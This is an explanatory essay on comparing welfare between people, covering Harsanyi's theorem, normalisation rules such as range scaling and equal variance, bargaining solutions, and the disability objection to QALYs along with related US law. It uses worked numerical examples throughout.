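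*w*₁ × Ana's utility + *w*₂ × Ben's utility,

apart from a constant that affects no choice.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The drug goes to Ben if Ana's and Ben's utilities each have a weight of 1, but to Ana, by 21 to 20, if hers have a weight of 2. Both choices satisfy the theorem. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the units. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we knew enough about the people concerned, and would otherwise depend on the observer's value judgements.

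An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a future AI that would act on humanity's combined preferences. ("CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The essay warns that an AI which ranks gambles by expected utility, but does not maximise some weighted sum, could choose an option that is worse for everyone. A commenter on the essay raises the problem of a "utility monster", which gets so much utility from everything that maximising the sum would give it all the resources. The reply is that the AI can multiply the monster's utilities by a small coefficient. This works mathematically, but the theorem is equally compatible with a large coefficient, so somebody has to decide that it should be small.

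The assumptions behind the weighted sum are also open to dispute. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to a drug, a planner may think it fairer to toss a coin than to hand the drug to one of them. No weighted sum can rank the toss above both outcomes, because the toss's value lies between the values of the two outcomes. Anyone who thinks the toss is better must therefore either deny that the planner must rank gambles by expected utility or redescribe the outcomes so that "Ana wins a fair draw" differs from "Ana simply gets the drug".

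Sen's deeper objection, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report, was that the result is "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to represent a planner's preferences with numbers but not that those numbers measure anyone's welfare. Suppose Ben is indifferent between eight more years for certain and an even chance of twenty years or none. If none is 0 and twenty years is 1, eight years must have an expected utility of 0.5. Ben would make the same choices whether eight years did him half as much good as twenty, or did him only 40 per cent as much good and he disliked risk.

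In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) traces the dispute to this gap. He and Sen had argued that expected utility theory supplies only an ordering, whereas utilitarianism needs a cardinal measure of how well off people are. Sen also wanted a result in which people's weights stay fixed whatever their utilities are. Mongin (1994) responded by extending the theorem to many possible sets of utilities at once.

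### The impartial observer and extended preferences

In Harsanyi's other argument, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person in society and chooses as a rational gambler would. With the original numbers for Ana and Ben, giving the drug to Ana is worth (9 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6 to the observer, and giving it to Ben is worth (7 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6.5. The equal chances explain why everyone counts equally, which the aggregation theorem does not.

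But the observer can only average these numbers if they are already on one scale. Harsanyi's observer puts them on one scale by forming extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, the observer considers whether they would rather live Ana's life with Ana's tastes or Ben's life with Ben's. If the observer imagined Ana's life with their own tastes, the answer would only show what they think of how she lives.

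Two well-informed observers may disagree about whose life they would rather have. Suppose Ana is a scholar with constant back pain and work that absorbs her, and Ben is a healthy gardener with a pleasant routine and no great ambitions. One observer would rather be Ana and the other would rather be Ben, though both can describe the two lives accurately. If their extended preferences give the hospital different totals, averaging their numbers would require comparing one observer's scale with the other's, which is the original problem again.

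Harsanyi argued that all people share the same basic psychology. Anyone's tastes result from their biology and upbringing, so an observer who took on everything that shaped Ana would come to want what Ana wants. On this view, observers disagree only because of ignorance. However, an observer who knows what caused Ana's tastes can predict what she will choose, but must still judge how good her life is compared with Ben's. Two observers could agree on every cause and still weigh absorbing work and freedom from pain differently.

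Pivato suggests a more modest use of the same ability, since people may judge welfare accurately only between minds much like their own. A young parent can compare two young parents, and someone with chronic pain can compare two patients who have it. If these local judgements are consistent where they overlap, they can be linked into longer chains. The method could not compare two people whom no chain connects, and it relies on judges who recognise the limits of their understanding.

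### Hausman's argument against preference accounts

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the real difficulty lies in the theory that welfare is getting what one prefers. On that theory, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, regardless of how they feel. Saying that Ana is better off than Ben must then mean that the world matches her preferences more fully than it matches his.

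Ordinal rankings alone don't let us compare two people's welfare, except at the extremes. If Ana has her favourite outcome and Ben has his least favourite, she is better off. If both have outcomes somewhere in between, their rankings don't show how far each is from the top or bottom. Counting the options each person ranks below their present outcome doesn't solve this, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options and on which ones each person happens to have imagined. If gambles count as options, infinitely many rank above and below each person's present outcome, so counting cannot show who is better off.

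Cardinal numbers help compare welfare between people only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. Hausman argued that anyone who defines welfare as preference satisfaction must then treat everyone at the top as equally well off, and likewise everyone at the bottom. Two people at the bottom have no satisfied preferences, so on this theory neither can be worse off than the other. Economists had previously defended the same rule as fair.

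The results are implausible. If two people live the same comfortable life, the one who can imagine extraordinary bliss counts as worse off than the one with a limited imagination, because that life is further from the top of their ranking. Hausman concluded that we should reject the theory, because morality requires comparisons of welfare, and a theory that yields either no comparisons or the wrong ones cannot be right about what welfare is.

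Some preference theorists answer that strength of desire is a psychological fact, so two people who each get the outcome they least prefer may differ in how badly they wanted to avoid it. Hausman responds that this brings in something beyond the satisfaction of preferences. He seems right about the strict definition that many economists profess. His objection is weaker against a theory that openly counts strength of desire, but such a theory must explain how to compare that strength between people, and Jevons's doubt applies directly to that comparison.

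Others reject the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Arthur Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), took utility to mean the satisfaction a person feels, and noted that it does not always match the strength of the desire. On this view, comparing welfare means comparing people's feelings, although it is hard to know what another person feels (the problem of other minds). Still others treat satisfied preferences only as evidence of welfare. Hausman objected that preferences are too hard to measure to be good evidence, and that economists who take this position still need to explain what welfare is.

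List accepts that evidence alone will not settle comparisons of welfare, but argues that they are still possible. People can agree to treat certain situations as equally good for everyone, just as translators agree on a dictionary. Such comparisons depend on a moral decision. This might suit Hausman's critics of the preference theory better than its defenders, because the agreement no longer follows from anybody's preferences.

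### Partial comparability

*Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a middle position in a debate that often treats comparisons of welfare as either exact or meaningless. Sen's best-known example is Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome. We don't need an exact exchange rate between Nero's welfare and other Romans' to be sure that his pleasure did not outweigh their losses. If 100,000 Romans each lost 10 units and Nero gained 50, the fire did more good than harm only if one of Nero's units was worth more than 20,000 of anyone else's.

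In Sen's model, the exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's is unknown but lies within a range. One option is better than another if it has the larger total welfare at every rate in the range. If one option has the larger total at some rates and the other does at others, the model does not rank them.

Suppose Ana would gain 2 of her units and Ben would gain 3 of his, and one of her units is worth between half and twice as much as one of his. Her gain is then worth between 1 and 4 of his units, so we cannot say who would gain more. If Ben's gain were 5, it would be larger at every rate in that range. If the range were instead 0.8 to 1.25, Ana's gain would be worth between 1.6 and 2.5 of Ben's units, so his original gain of 3 would be larger.

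Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Rough comparisons are least useful for choosing between individuals in similar circumstances, as a program that allocates a scarce drug must routinely do.

A gap in the ranking is also different from a tie. If Ana and Ben were tied, raising her gain from 2 to 2.2 would put her ahead. With the wide range, a gain of 2.2 is worth between 1.1 and 4.4 of Ben's units, so it is still unclear whose gain is larger. Software that records such pairs as equal will therefore be inconsistent, because it will treat both of Ana's possible gains as equal to Ben's even though one is larger than the other. Its designers need to decide separately how to handle pairs the ranking can't order,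 for instance by lottery or by asking a committee.

The gaps in these comparisons may exist because we don't know enough, or because there is no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2009) allows for both interpretations. Better measurement could narrow the range of possible exchange rates if the problem is ignorance, but if there is no fact to discover, a precise rate would be a choice presented as a measurement.

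### What QALYs do instead

Health economists avoid unknown exchange rates by giving full health the value 1 and being dead the value 0 for everybody. Formally this works. Suppose Ana's utility is 11 in full health, 1 if dead and 9 in her present state. Her health weight is then

(9 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 0.8.

If we replace *u* with 10*u* + 3, we still get (93 − 13) ÷ (113 − 13) = 0.8, because the arbitrary zero and unit cancel. List shows in general that when two states each have the same value for everyone, preferences between gambles are enough to make both levels and gains comparable between people.

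The stipulation is hard to believe as a claim about welfare. Two people may both be in full health while one is lonely and grieving and the other loves her life, and nothing suggests that a year does them equal good. Being dead may not be equally bad for everyone either, at least in their own view, since some people expect an afterlife. In any case, official value sets use the public's average weights, not Ana's own preferences.

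The stipulation makes more sense as a policy of equal treatment, under which a year in full health counts the same whoever lives it. Pivato accordingly lists QALYs among the measures people use in place of utility. He adds that this doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because someone still has to justify applying one index to people with very different aims. Slight stiffness in one hand may end a violinist's career but barely trouble a lawyer. If both report slight problems with their usual activities, the value set assigns them the same value.

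One way to tell a policy from a measurement is to consider whether new evidence would change it. Suppose a convincing study found that cheerful people get twice as much welfare from a healthy year as gloomy people. If QALYs measured welfare, health services would have to double the figures for cheerful patients. They would have good reason to refuse, just as nobody gives extra votes to citizens who care more about an election. But a service that refused could no longer claim that maximizing QALYs maximizes welfare. It would have a reason to value everyone's healthy years equally, but it would still need a separate argument for giving a drug to the patients who would gain the most QALYs.

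## Rules for putting different people on one scale

Normalisation means fixing the zero and unit of each person's utility function so that we can add the numbers. One example is setting full health to 1 and being dead to 0 for everybody, but other normalisations cover any kind of outcome. We cannot learn from any normalisation how one person's welfare compares with another's. Normalisations are procedures for someone who has to add anyway, and each has a justification and a typical way of going wrong.

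Suppose a clinic can afford one of four programmes, W, X, Y and Z, and the choice affects two patients, Ann and Ben.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann wants W and is nearly indifferent between the other options. Ben wants X or Y and doesn't mind which. The numbers describe choices between gambles, so Ann finds X exactly as good as a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of W and a 95 per cent chance of Z.

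### Range scaling

The simplest normalisation gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1:

scaled utility = (utility − worst) ÷ (best − worst).

Ann's and Ben's numbers are already on this scale. The totals are 1 for W, 1.05 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, so the clinic runs X.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) defend this rule as a form of impartiality. They measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another by the equivalent increase in that person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Ann's preference for W over X has a strength of 0.95. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two options, and everyone else is indifferent, Karni and Weymark require the planner to be indifferent too. This condition makes the weights in the sum equal, whereas Harsanyi's theorem leaves them unspecified.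 Following Robbins, they assume that people have the same capacity for wellbeing, but acknowledge that this may not be true.

The rule does badly when one person has more at stake than another. Suppose one dose of a painkiller could relieve either Carl's agony or Dora's mild headache. For each patient, getting the dose is the best option and going without is the worst, so each would gain 1 and the result is a tie. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) mentions a similar objection from the 1950s about gambles over one dollar for a rich person and a poor one. It reports that defenders think it is fair to count everyone's best option equally, though they do not claim those options are equally good for everyone. That seems reasonable for choosing a party venue, but not for deciding whose pain to relieve.

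One remedy is to scale each person's utilities over all the options they might ever face. Carl's agony would then be near the bottom of his range, but Dora's headache would not be near the bottom of hers. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends this broader scaling but notes that it is much harder to use. The paper also shows that scaling each decision separately can lead to cycles, where A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. When there are only two options, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so adding the scores amounts to majority voting, which can produce such cycles.

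### Equal variance

Range scaling doesn't account for how a person's other options are spread between the best and the worst. The clinic's four programmes form six pairs. Ben's utilities differ by 1 in four of these pairs, while Ann's differ by 0.95 or more in three and by at most 0.05 in the other three. Ben therefore has more influence on the result, only because he regards every programme as either excellent or useless.

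Equal variance corrects for this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from their average:

scaled utility = utility ÷ standard deviation.

Ann's standard deviation is about 0.43 and Ben's is 0.5, so the rule multiplies her numbers by about 2.35 and his by 2. W now scores 2.35 and X scores 0.05 × 2.35 + 2 = 2.12, so the clinic runs W instead.

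*Statistical normalization methods* defends equal variance as the best way to give everyone an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no effect on the total, and the further a person's utilities are from indifference, the more effect they have. If we treat each person's utilities as the coordinates of a point, the straight-line distance to the nearest point of indifference is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. Other ways of measuring distance lead to range scaling, or to a rule based on the average distance from the median. The paper's case for equal variance rests partly on a separate argument, based on voting power, that also supports it.

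Sen once suggested a counterexample to the claim that range scaling is uniquely fair: give each person's worst option 0 and make their scores add up to 1. This rule is less fair than it looks, because it gives more weight to people who like fewer options. With four options, someone who likes only one gives it a score of 1, while someone who dislikes only one gives the other three a third each, so the first person's preference counts three times as much.

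### Adding and removing options

Z is the worst option for both patients, so removing it should make no difference. The table shows what happens when the clinic drops Z and when someone proposes a fifth programme, V, which Ann values at 0 and Ben at −1.

| Options | Range scaling | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | X beats W, 1.05 to 1 | W beats X, 2.35 to 2.12 |
| Without Z | X beats W, 1.05 to 1 | X beats W, 2.23 to 2.17 |
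| With V added | W beats X, 1.50 to 1.05 | W beats X, 2.53 to 1.46 |

Dropping Z changes the winner under equal variance, because it raises Ann's standard deviation and lowers Ben's. An online essay, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, gives a similar example in which removing an option nobody wants turns a clear winner into a tie. Dropping Z doesn't affect range scaling, because each patient still has another option at 0. But adding V, another option nobody would choose, doubles Ben's range. This halves his scaled preference for X over W, so W wins.

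Both rules violate Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on what people think of those two. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that any rule based on strength of preference must violate it, because we can only tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another by comparing them with other options. They weaken Arrow's conditions and show that range scaling is the only rule that meets the weaker set.

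Even if that is right, whoever writes the list of options gains power over the result. A manager who wants W can get it by adding V. Using the same list for every decision would prevent this, but there is often no natural list to use. For example, incomes have no upper limit.

### Just-noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit in 1881 that does not depend on a list of options. He treated the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive as equal for everybody. Psychologists call such a step a just-noticeable difference, and usually set the threshold at a change that people detect 75 per cent of the time. If δ is the smallest difference in utility that a person notices, the rule is to maximise the sum of

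utility ÷ δ.

Suppose a rule scores each programme by adding up the steps that each person notices between it and their worst programme. Ann ranks W best and Y worst, with X one step above Y. Ben ranks X best and W worst. If both notice 20 steps between their worst and best programmes, X beats W by 21 steps to 20. If Ben notices only 10, W wins by 20 to 11.

Argenziano and Gilboa (*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, 2018) derive this sum from the condition that, when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it if that person does and be indifferent if that person cannot tell the difference. They argue that the rule also matches common moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the door, while other drivers do not. A poor person notices the loss of an amount of money that a rich person would not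 miss.

The rule works less well for wine, because it always gives the fine wine to a connoisseur, who notices many steps between it and an ordinary one. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the other person could learn to appreciate good wine, so a planner who looks further ahead would share it. That doesn't help anyone who cannot learn. It also doesn't address Edgeworth's assumption that all barely noticeable changes matter equally, although a barely noticeable increase in severe pain seems to matter more than a barely noticeable improvement in a drink.

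Changes too small to notice can also add up. Argenziano and Gilboa criticise economist Yew-Kwang Ng's earlier version of the theory, under which it is good to take a cent from someone who will not notice and give it to someone who will. A program following that version could approve the transfer repeatedly until the first person was noticeably poorer. Argenziano and Gilboa's condition avoids this because it applies only when everyone else's situation stays exactly the same.

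### Equivalent income and equivalent healthy years

Another approach is to express each person's situation as an amount of a common unit, such as money. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with full health, they would find as good as their actual income and health. If someone with asthma earns £30,000 and would find £22,000 without asthma just as good, their equivalent income is £22,000.

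Equivalent healthy years work in the same way, using the time trade-off question: how many healthy years would be as good as this life? Because people judge whole lives, the method does not need to assume constant proportional trade-off.

Both measures respect people's own priorities, but someone has to choose the reference point. Suppose Grace earns £30,000 a year and has back pain, and would give up £12,000 of it to be free of the pain. Henry earns £20,000 and is healthy, and would accept the same pain for an extra £4,000.

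| Reference point | Grace | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | £18,000 | £20,000 |
| Back pain | £30,000 | £24,000 |

Grace is worse off than Henry if the reference is full health, but better off if it is back pain. Full health is an obvious reference here, but there is no similarly obvious one for family size or type of work.

A program that maximised the sum of equivalent incomes would tend to treat richer people first, because they can usually give up more money for the same cure. Equivalent healthy years avoid this bias, but they give a healthy year in poverty the same value as one in comfort.

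Fleurbaey and Zuber scale people's utility functions so that everyone at the poverty line has the same utility and gains the same amount from an extra pound. If people dislike risk, each extra pound adds less than the one before, so anyone below the line gains more from a pound than anyone above it and takes priority. Suppose the line is £12,000, one person's utility follows the logarithm of income and another's follows the square root, and both gain 1 from a pound at the line. At £6,000 they would gain 2 and 1.41, and at £24,000 they would gain 0.5 and 0.71. However, someone has to choose the poverty line, and people with the same income get different priority depending on how much they dislike risk.

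### Bargaining rules and the fallback

The mathematician John Nash published a theory of bargaining in 1950 that needs no common unit. It starts from a fallback, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree, and maximises the product of their gains over it:

(Ann's utility − her fallback) × (Ben's utility − his fallback).

Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. If the fallback is Z, X has a product of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the other programmes have 0. Both patients can gain substantially if they draw lots between W and X. When W has a probability of *p*, the product is

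(0.05 + 0.95*p*) × (1 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* is about 0.47.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, published in 1975, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain without leaving anyone else below their fallback, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With Z as the fallback, Ann and Ben could each gain at most 1, so the rule sets 0.05 + 0.95*p* equal to 1 − *p*. This gives W a probability of 0.49 and each patient 51 per cent of their maximum gain.

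Neither solution compares Ann's welfare with Ben's, but both depend heavily on the fallback:

| What happens without an agreement | Chance of W, Nash | Chance of W, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 47% | 49% |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 22% | 24% |
| Even chance of W or Z | 74% | 74% |

The programmes and the patients' preferences are the same in every row. If Ben already has an even chance of getting what he wants, Ann's chance of W falls by more than half. This makes sense in a negotiation, where the person with less to lose can hold out for more. But in a hospital, the fallback may reflect who has private insurance or who joined a list first, and the rule would carry that advantage into the result. Whoever sets the fallback therefore makes the ethical decision that would otherwise be made by choosing a unit.

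Avoiding comparisons also means ignoring how large each person's gain is. Suppose two patients need the same liver and the fallback is no transplant for either. Giving the liver to one leaves the other with no gain, so the product of their gains is zero whoever gets it. If lotteries are allowed, both bargaining rules give each patient a 50 per cent chance, even if one would live twenty years longer and the other only one year. To favour the patient who would gain more, the hospital has to compare their gains.

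### Exaggeration and the utility monster

If software adds up the utilities that people report, Ann can get her way by multiplying all her numbers by a thousand. Range scaling and equal variance both undo the multiplication, but people can still gain by lying. Under range scaling, Ann can report 0 for X instead of 0.05. W, X and Y then tie at 1, and drawing lots would give her a one in three chance of W.

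Under equal variance, W wins, so Ben is the one with a reason to lie. He can report 0.5 for both Y and Z. This lowers the standard deviation of his scores from 0.5 to 0.35, so his preference for X over W counts for 2.83 instead of 2. X then beats W by 2.95 to 2.35.

Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* examines what happens when people divide goods under range scaling and everyone reports strategically. Any division that a market would produce if everyone had the same income is stable, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Under some conditions, these are the only stable divisions (leaving aside random reports). A stable division need not be the one with the largest total of honest scores.

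Very large utilities may also be genuine, as with Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gains far more welfare from resources than anyone else does. Range scaling stops the monster from taking everything by counting its best option as 1, like everyone else's, however much welfare it would actually gain. The same cap made Carl's agony count no more than Dora's headache. The cap is a sensible safeguard if the monster is lying, but if it is telling the truth, the planner disregards most of its welfare.

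Neither rule limits how many people a group can add to the sum. A commenter on *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* points out that parents could gain influence by raising many children who share their preferences. If software calculates the sum, a group could gain influence faster by registering false patients.

### Sums and products as compromises

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the solutions that a sum recommends or those that a Nash product recommends. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, which would affect three groups of equal size. Depending on the question, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives or lowered the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, the two main proposals were as follows:

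| Saving per visit | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. Each of these four conditions produced 216 answers to questions on which the rules disagreed. Without charts, 54 per cent of the answers matched the product and 17 per cent matched the sum. With charts, including when participants saw only the one representing the sum, 67 to 76 per cent matched the product and 11 to 18 per cent matched the sum. Random guessing would have given 33 per cent for each.

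The result is consistent with people accepting that welfare should be added up across groups. The scenarios gave amounts of money and time, not utilities, and the first few dollars may do a group more good than the next fifty. Ranking proposals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so a utilitarian who believed that each doubling of the saving did equal good could choose the equal proposal. Asking for a compromise may also have encouraged people to choose a proposal that left no group out.

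The fallback also affects which proposal wins. Moore and colleagues set it at 1, so the unequal proposal leaves one group with almost nothing. If every group were already saving $99 and we multiplied the new totals, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, with 100 × 200 × 200 = 4,000,000 against 150 × 150 × 150 = 3,375,000.

In practice, the two rules rarely lead to different recommendations. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral and social judgements, the recommendations differed in about 1 per cent of cases. A system that makes millions of decisions would still face many such cases.

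They also gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4, the strongest model tested, chose the proposal favoured by the product even more often than people did. But it often failed to choose a proposal that both rules favoured. In the scenarios that used only the values 1, 51 and 101, it chose that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product, whereas people beat chance in every condition. The smaller models performed closer to chance, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

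## How much each person's gain should count: disability, age and need

Once everyone's gains are on one scale, a health service can add them up and treat whoever would gain the most. That rule works against people whose health will stay poor whatever doctors do. Suppose Ruth and Tom will both die today without an operation, and the surgeons have time for only one of them. Either would live for another ten years with the operation. Tom would be in full health, while Ruth has a permanent disability with a health weight of 0.6. Saving Tom gains 10 QALYs and saving Ruth gains 10 × 0.6 = 6, so software that maximises QALYs would select Tom for the operation.

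Members of the public usually choose the 0.6, and people with the disability might well choose a higher number. But any weight below 1 ranks Ruth below Tom, so asking different people would not change the decision.

### Harris's double jeopardy argument

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, called the QALY fatally flawed as a way of setting priorities. One patient choosing between two treatments can sensibly prefer a shorter, healthier life to a longer one in pain, but Harris denied that this helps us choose between two patients. Ruth might give up four of her ten years to be free of her disability, but it doesn't follow that Tom's ten years without a disability matter more than hers. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Harris argued that almost everyone values their own life equally, and that society should value its members' lives in the same way.

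He also called the result double jeopardy. *The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014) quotes his argument that when a disaster leaves someone with a poor quality of life, the QALY calculation imposes "a second and perhaps graver misfortune" by ruling her out for lifesaving treatment because of the first.

Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that negative weights make the problem worse. If Ruth's weight were −0.2, saving her would count as a loss of 2 QALYs, just as extra years below the neutral point count as a loss of wellbeing-years. Yet most people in states with negative weights consider their lives well worth living.

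### Replies to Harris

Defenders of the QALY often answer that the weights only record what the public prefers, and that using them gets the most health from a fixed budget. But the interviews used to set the weights ask people about their own lives, not about which patient a doctor should save first. Nord (2005), in *Some Ethical Corrections to Valuing Health Programs*, reports that when people in several industrialised countries are asked about priorities between two equally ill groups who would both benefit substantially, most don't want to give strong priority to the group that would benefit more.

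Utilitarians reply that the calculation measures benefits, not the worth of Ruth or Tom as people. A year of a given quality counts the same whoever lives it. If surgeons could cure Ruth's disability, she would gain 0.4 QALYs a year that Tom could not, and the same software would put her first. On this view, choosing Tom insults Ruth no more than choosing him because he would live ten years and she would live six. Harris would also object to choosing Tom for his extra years, because he thinks a health service should count lives, not years.

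Another defence of the QALY rule is that people would choose it if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Someone with an equal chance of being Ruth or Tom has a 50 per cent chance of survival whichever patient the hospital saves. Saving Tom gives this person an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs, saving Ruth gives 3, and tossing a coin gives 4. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues used this argument against Harris, and defended it in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*. Harris objected that the QALY rule makes only half the population eligible for survival, while a lottery makes everyone eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues replied in *Another peep behind the veil* that even if everyone is certain to be eligible, each person's chance of survival is still only 50 per cent.

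They are right about the arithmetic. But Ruth already knows who she is, and the QALY rule gives her no chance of survival, while a coin toss would give her an even chance. The test shows which rule self-interested people would pick if they didn't know their own circumstances. It takes a further argument to show that this makes the rule fair to Ruth.

Treating the two lives alike also creates a consistency problem. If the surgeons could cure Ruth's disability during the operation, saving and curing her would be better than only saving her. If only saving her is as good as saving Tom, then saving and curing her must be better than saving Tom, even though either of them would have ten healthy years.

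Someone who believes that all lives count equally can avoid the problem by denying that the options have exact values. On this view, Ruth and Tom have equal claims to rescue, whatever their lives will be like afterwards, and quality matters only when choosing a treatment for one of them. The position is coherent, but it can't be expressed by giving each option a single score. Software that followed it would have to choose the patient first, perhaps by lottery, and then the best treatment for that patient.

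### Equal value of life and health years in total

Health economists have tried to fix the score itself. The equal value of life approach counts every added year as 1, whatever the patient's quality of life. Improvements in quality during years the patient would have lived anyway still count as QALYs. The health years in total measure also counts each added year as 1, but then adds any improvement in quality separately, as if the patient would otherwise have lived through the added years in their old state of health.

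| Ten more years of life | QALYs | Equal value of life | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Ruth, who keeps her disability | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Save Ruth and cure her disability | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Save Tom | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both repairs make saving Ruth count for as much as saving Tom, but the equal value of life approach adds nothing for curing her. If two drugs would each keep a dying patient alive for five years, one at a quality weight of 0.4 and the other at 0.8, the QALY gains are 2 and 4. Under equal value of life, both drugs score 5, so a program using that score would buy the drug with the smaller QALY gain if it were £1 cheaper.

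The economist Magnus Johannesson objected that the approach can therefore override what patients want for themselves, since many would accept a shorter life to have a better one. Nord concedes this, but thinks people reasonably use different standards when choosing for themselves and when sharing resources with others.

The "health years in total" measure does distinguish the two drugs. If the patient's old state had a weight of 0.4, the first drug scores 5 and the second scores 5 + 5 × 0.4 = 7. But the consistency problem returns in the middle row of the table, where ten healthy years for Ruth count for more than ten healthy years for Tom.

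The measure also leaves some disadvantages in place. If an illness has reduced both patients to 0.4, and treatment restores their former health and gives them five more years, Tom scores 5 + 5 × 0.6 = 8. Ruth scores 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6, because her disability limits how far she can recover. In *Is the QALY Fit for Purpose?*, Browne, Cryer and Stevens (2021) conclude that neither measure is a good substitute for the QALY, although they criticise the QALY strongly and a coalition that includes disabled people's groups funded their work. They cite a model of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, in which patients who had recently lost the ability to walk had a weight of 0.21. A drug that gave such a patient five more years in that state would count as only 1.05 QALYs.

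*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* compares these measures with GRACE, a method that lets improvements in quality of life count for less as quality rises. In its example, a treatment raises the chance of surviving a second period from 10 to 100 per cent. Quality of life in that period is 0.8 for patients without a prior disability and 0.4 for patients with one, so the treatment gains 0.72 QALYs (0.9 × 0.8) for the first group and 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) for the second. Equal value of life and health years in total both give 0.90 for each group, and GRACE gives 0.77 for each. GRACE's equal result depends on the new illness lowering both groups' quality of life by the same proportion, here 20 per cent.

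Franklin (2016), in *Calibrating QALYs to Respect Equality of Persons*, instead proposes redefining full health, which scores 1, as the best health each person could achieve within the available budget. Ruth's present state would then count as 1. Franklin acknowledges that this calibration shifts dramatically when technology or budgets change. If someone invented an affordable cure, Ruth's uncured state would drop from 1 to 0.6 even though nothing in her life had changed.

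### Limits on QALYs in US law

The disability objection has influenced the law more in the United States than in Britain. Beckstead and Ord write in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that the objection became a national issue after Oregon's attempts to use QALYs failed on antidiscrimination grounds. In 1992, federal officials rejected the state's plan for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

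The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the US government from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what Medicare covers or how much it pays. Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The Act also bars using similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability in this way, but researchers may still calculate QALYs.

In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule for organisations that receive its money, which include most hospitals and the state Medicaid programmes. It forbade them to use any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability, if doing so would deny disabled people a service or worsen their access to it. Under that rule, a hospital could not score Ruth at 6 and Tom at 10 to decide whom to save. Because the wording focuses on life extension, it leaves more room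 for using health weights to compare treatments that only improve quality of life.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. In February 2024 the House of Representatives narrowly passed the Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act, which would have banned QALYs and similar measures from coverage and payment decisions across federal health programmes, including Medicaid. The Senate did not vote on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

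### Years or lives

Disabled people can still receive lower priority when every year of life counts equally, because some disabilities shorten life. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* separates this effect from that of health weights with an example. There is enough treatment for ten people. Those without a disability would live 20 more years at a health weight of 1, and those with one would live 15 more years at 0.8. Treating nine people without a disability and one with it produces 9 × 20 + 15 × 0.8 = 192 QALYs, while treating five of each produces 160. Without the health weights, the totals are 195 and 175 life-years, so the first plan still ranks higher.

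Counting lives would make the two plans equal, since each saves ten people. But *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) points out that counting lives, as Harris does, would require a hospital that has to choose to give two 90-year-olds an extra month each rather than one teenager several more decades. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* raises a similar difficulty about donor hearts. If children with Down syndrome should have an equal chance of a heart, the same principle gives an equal chance to babies with trisomy 18, a genetic condition that very often causes death in childhood.

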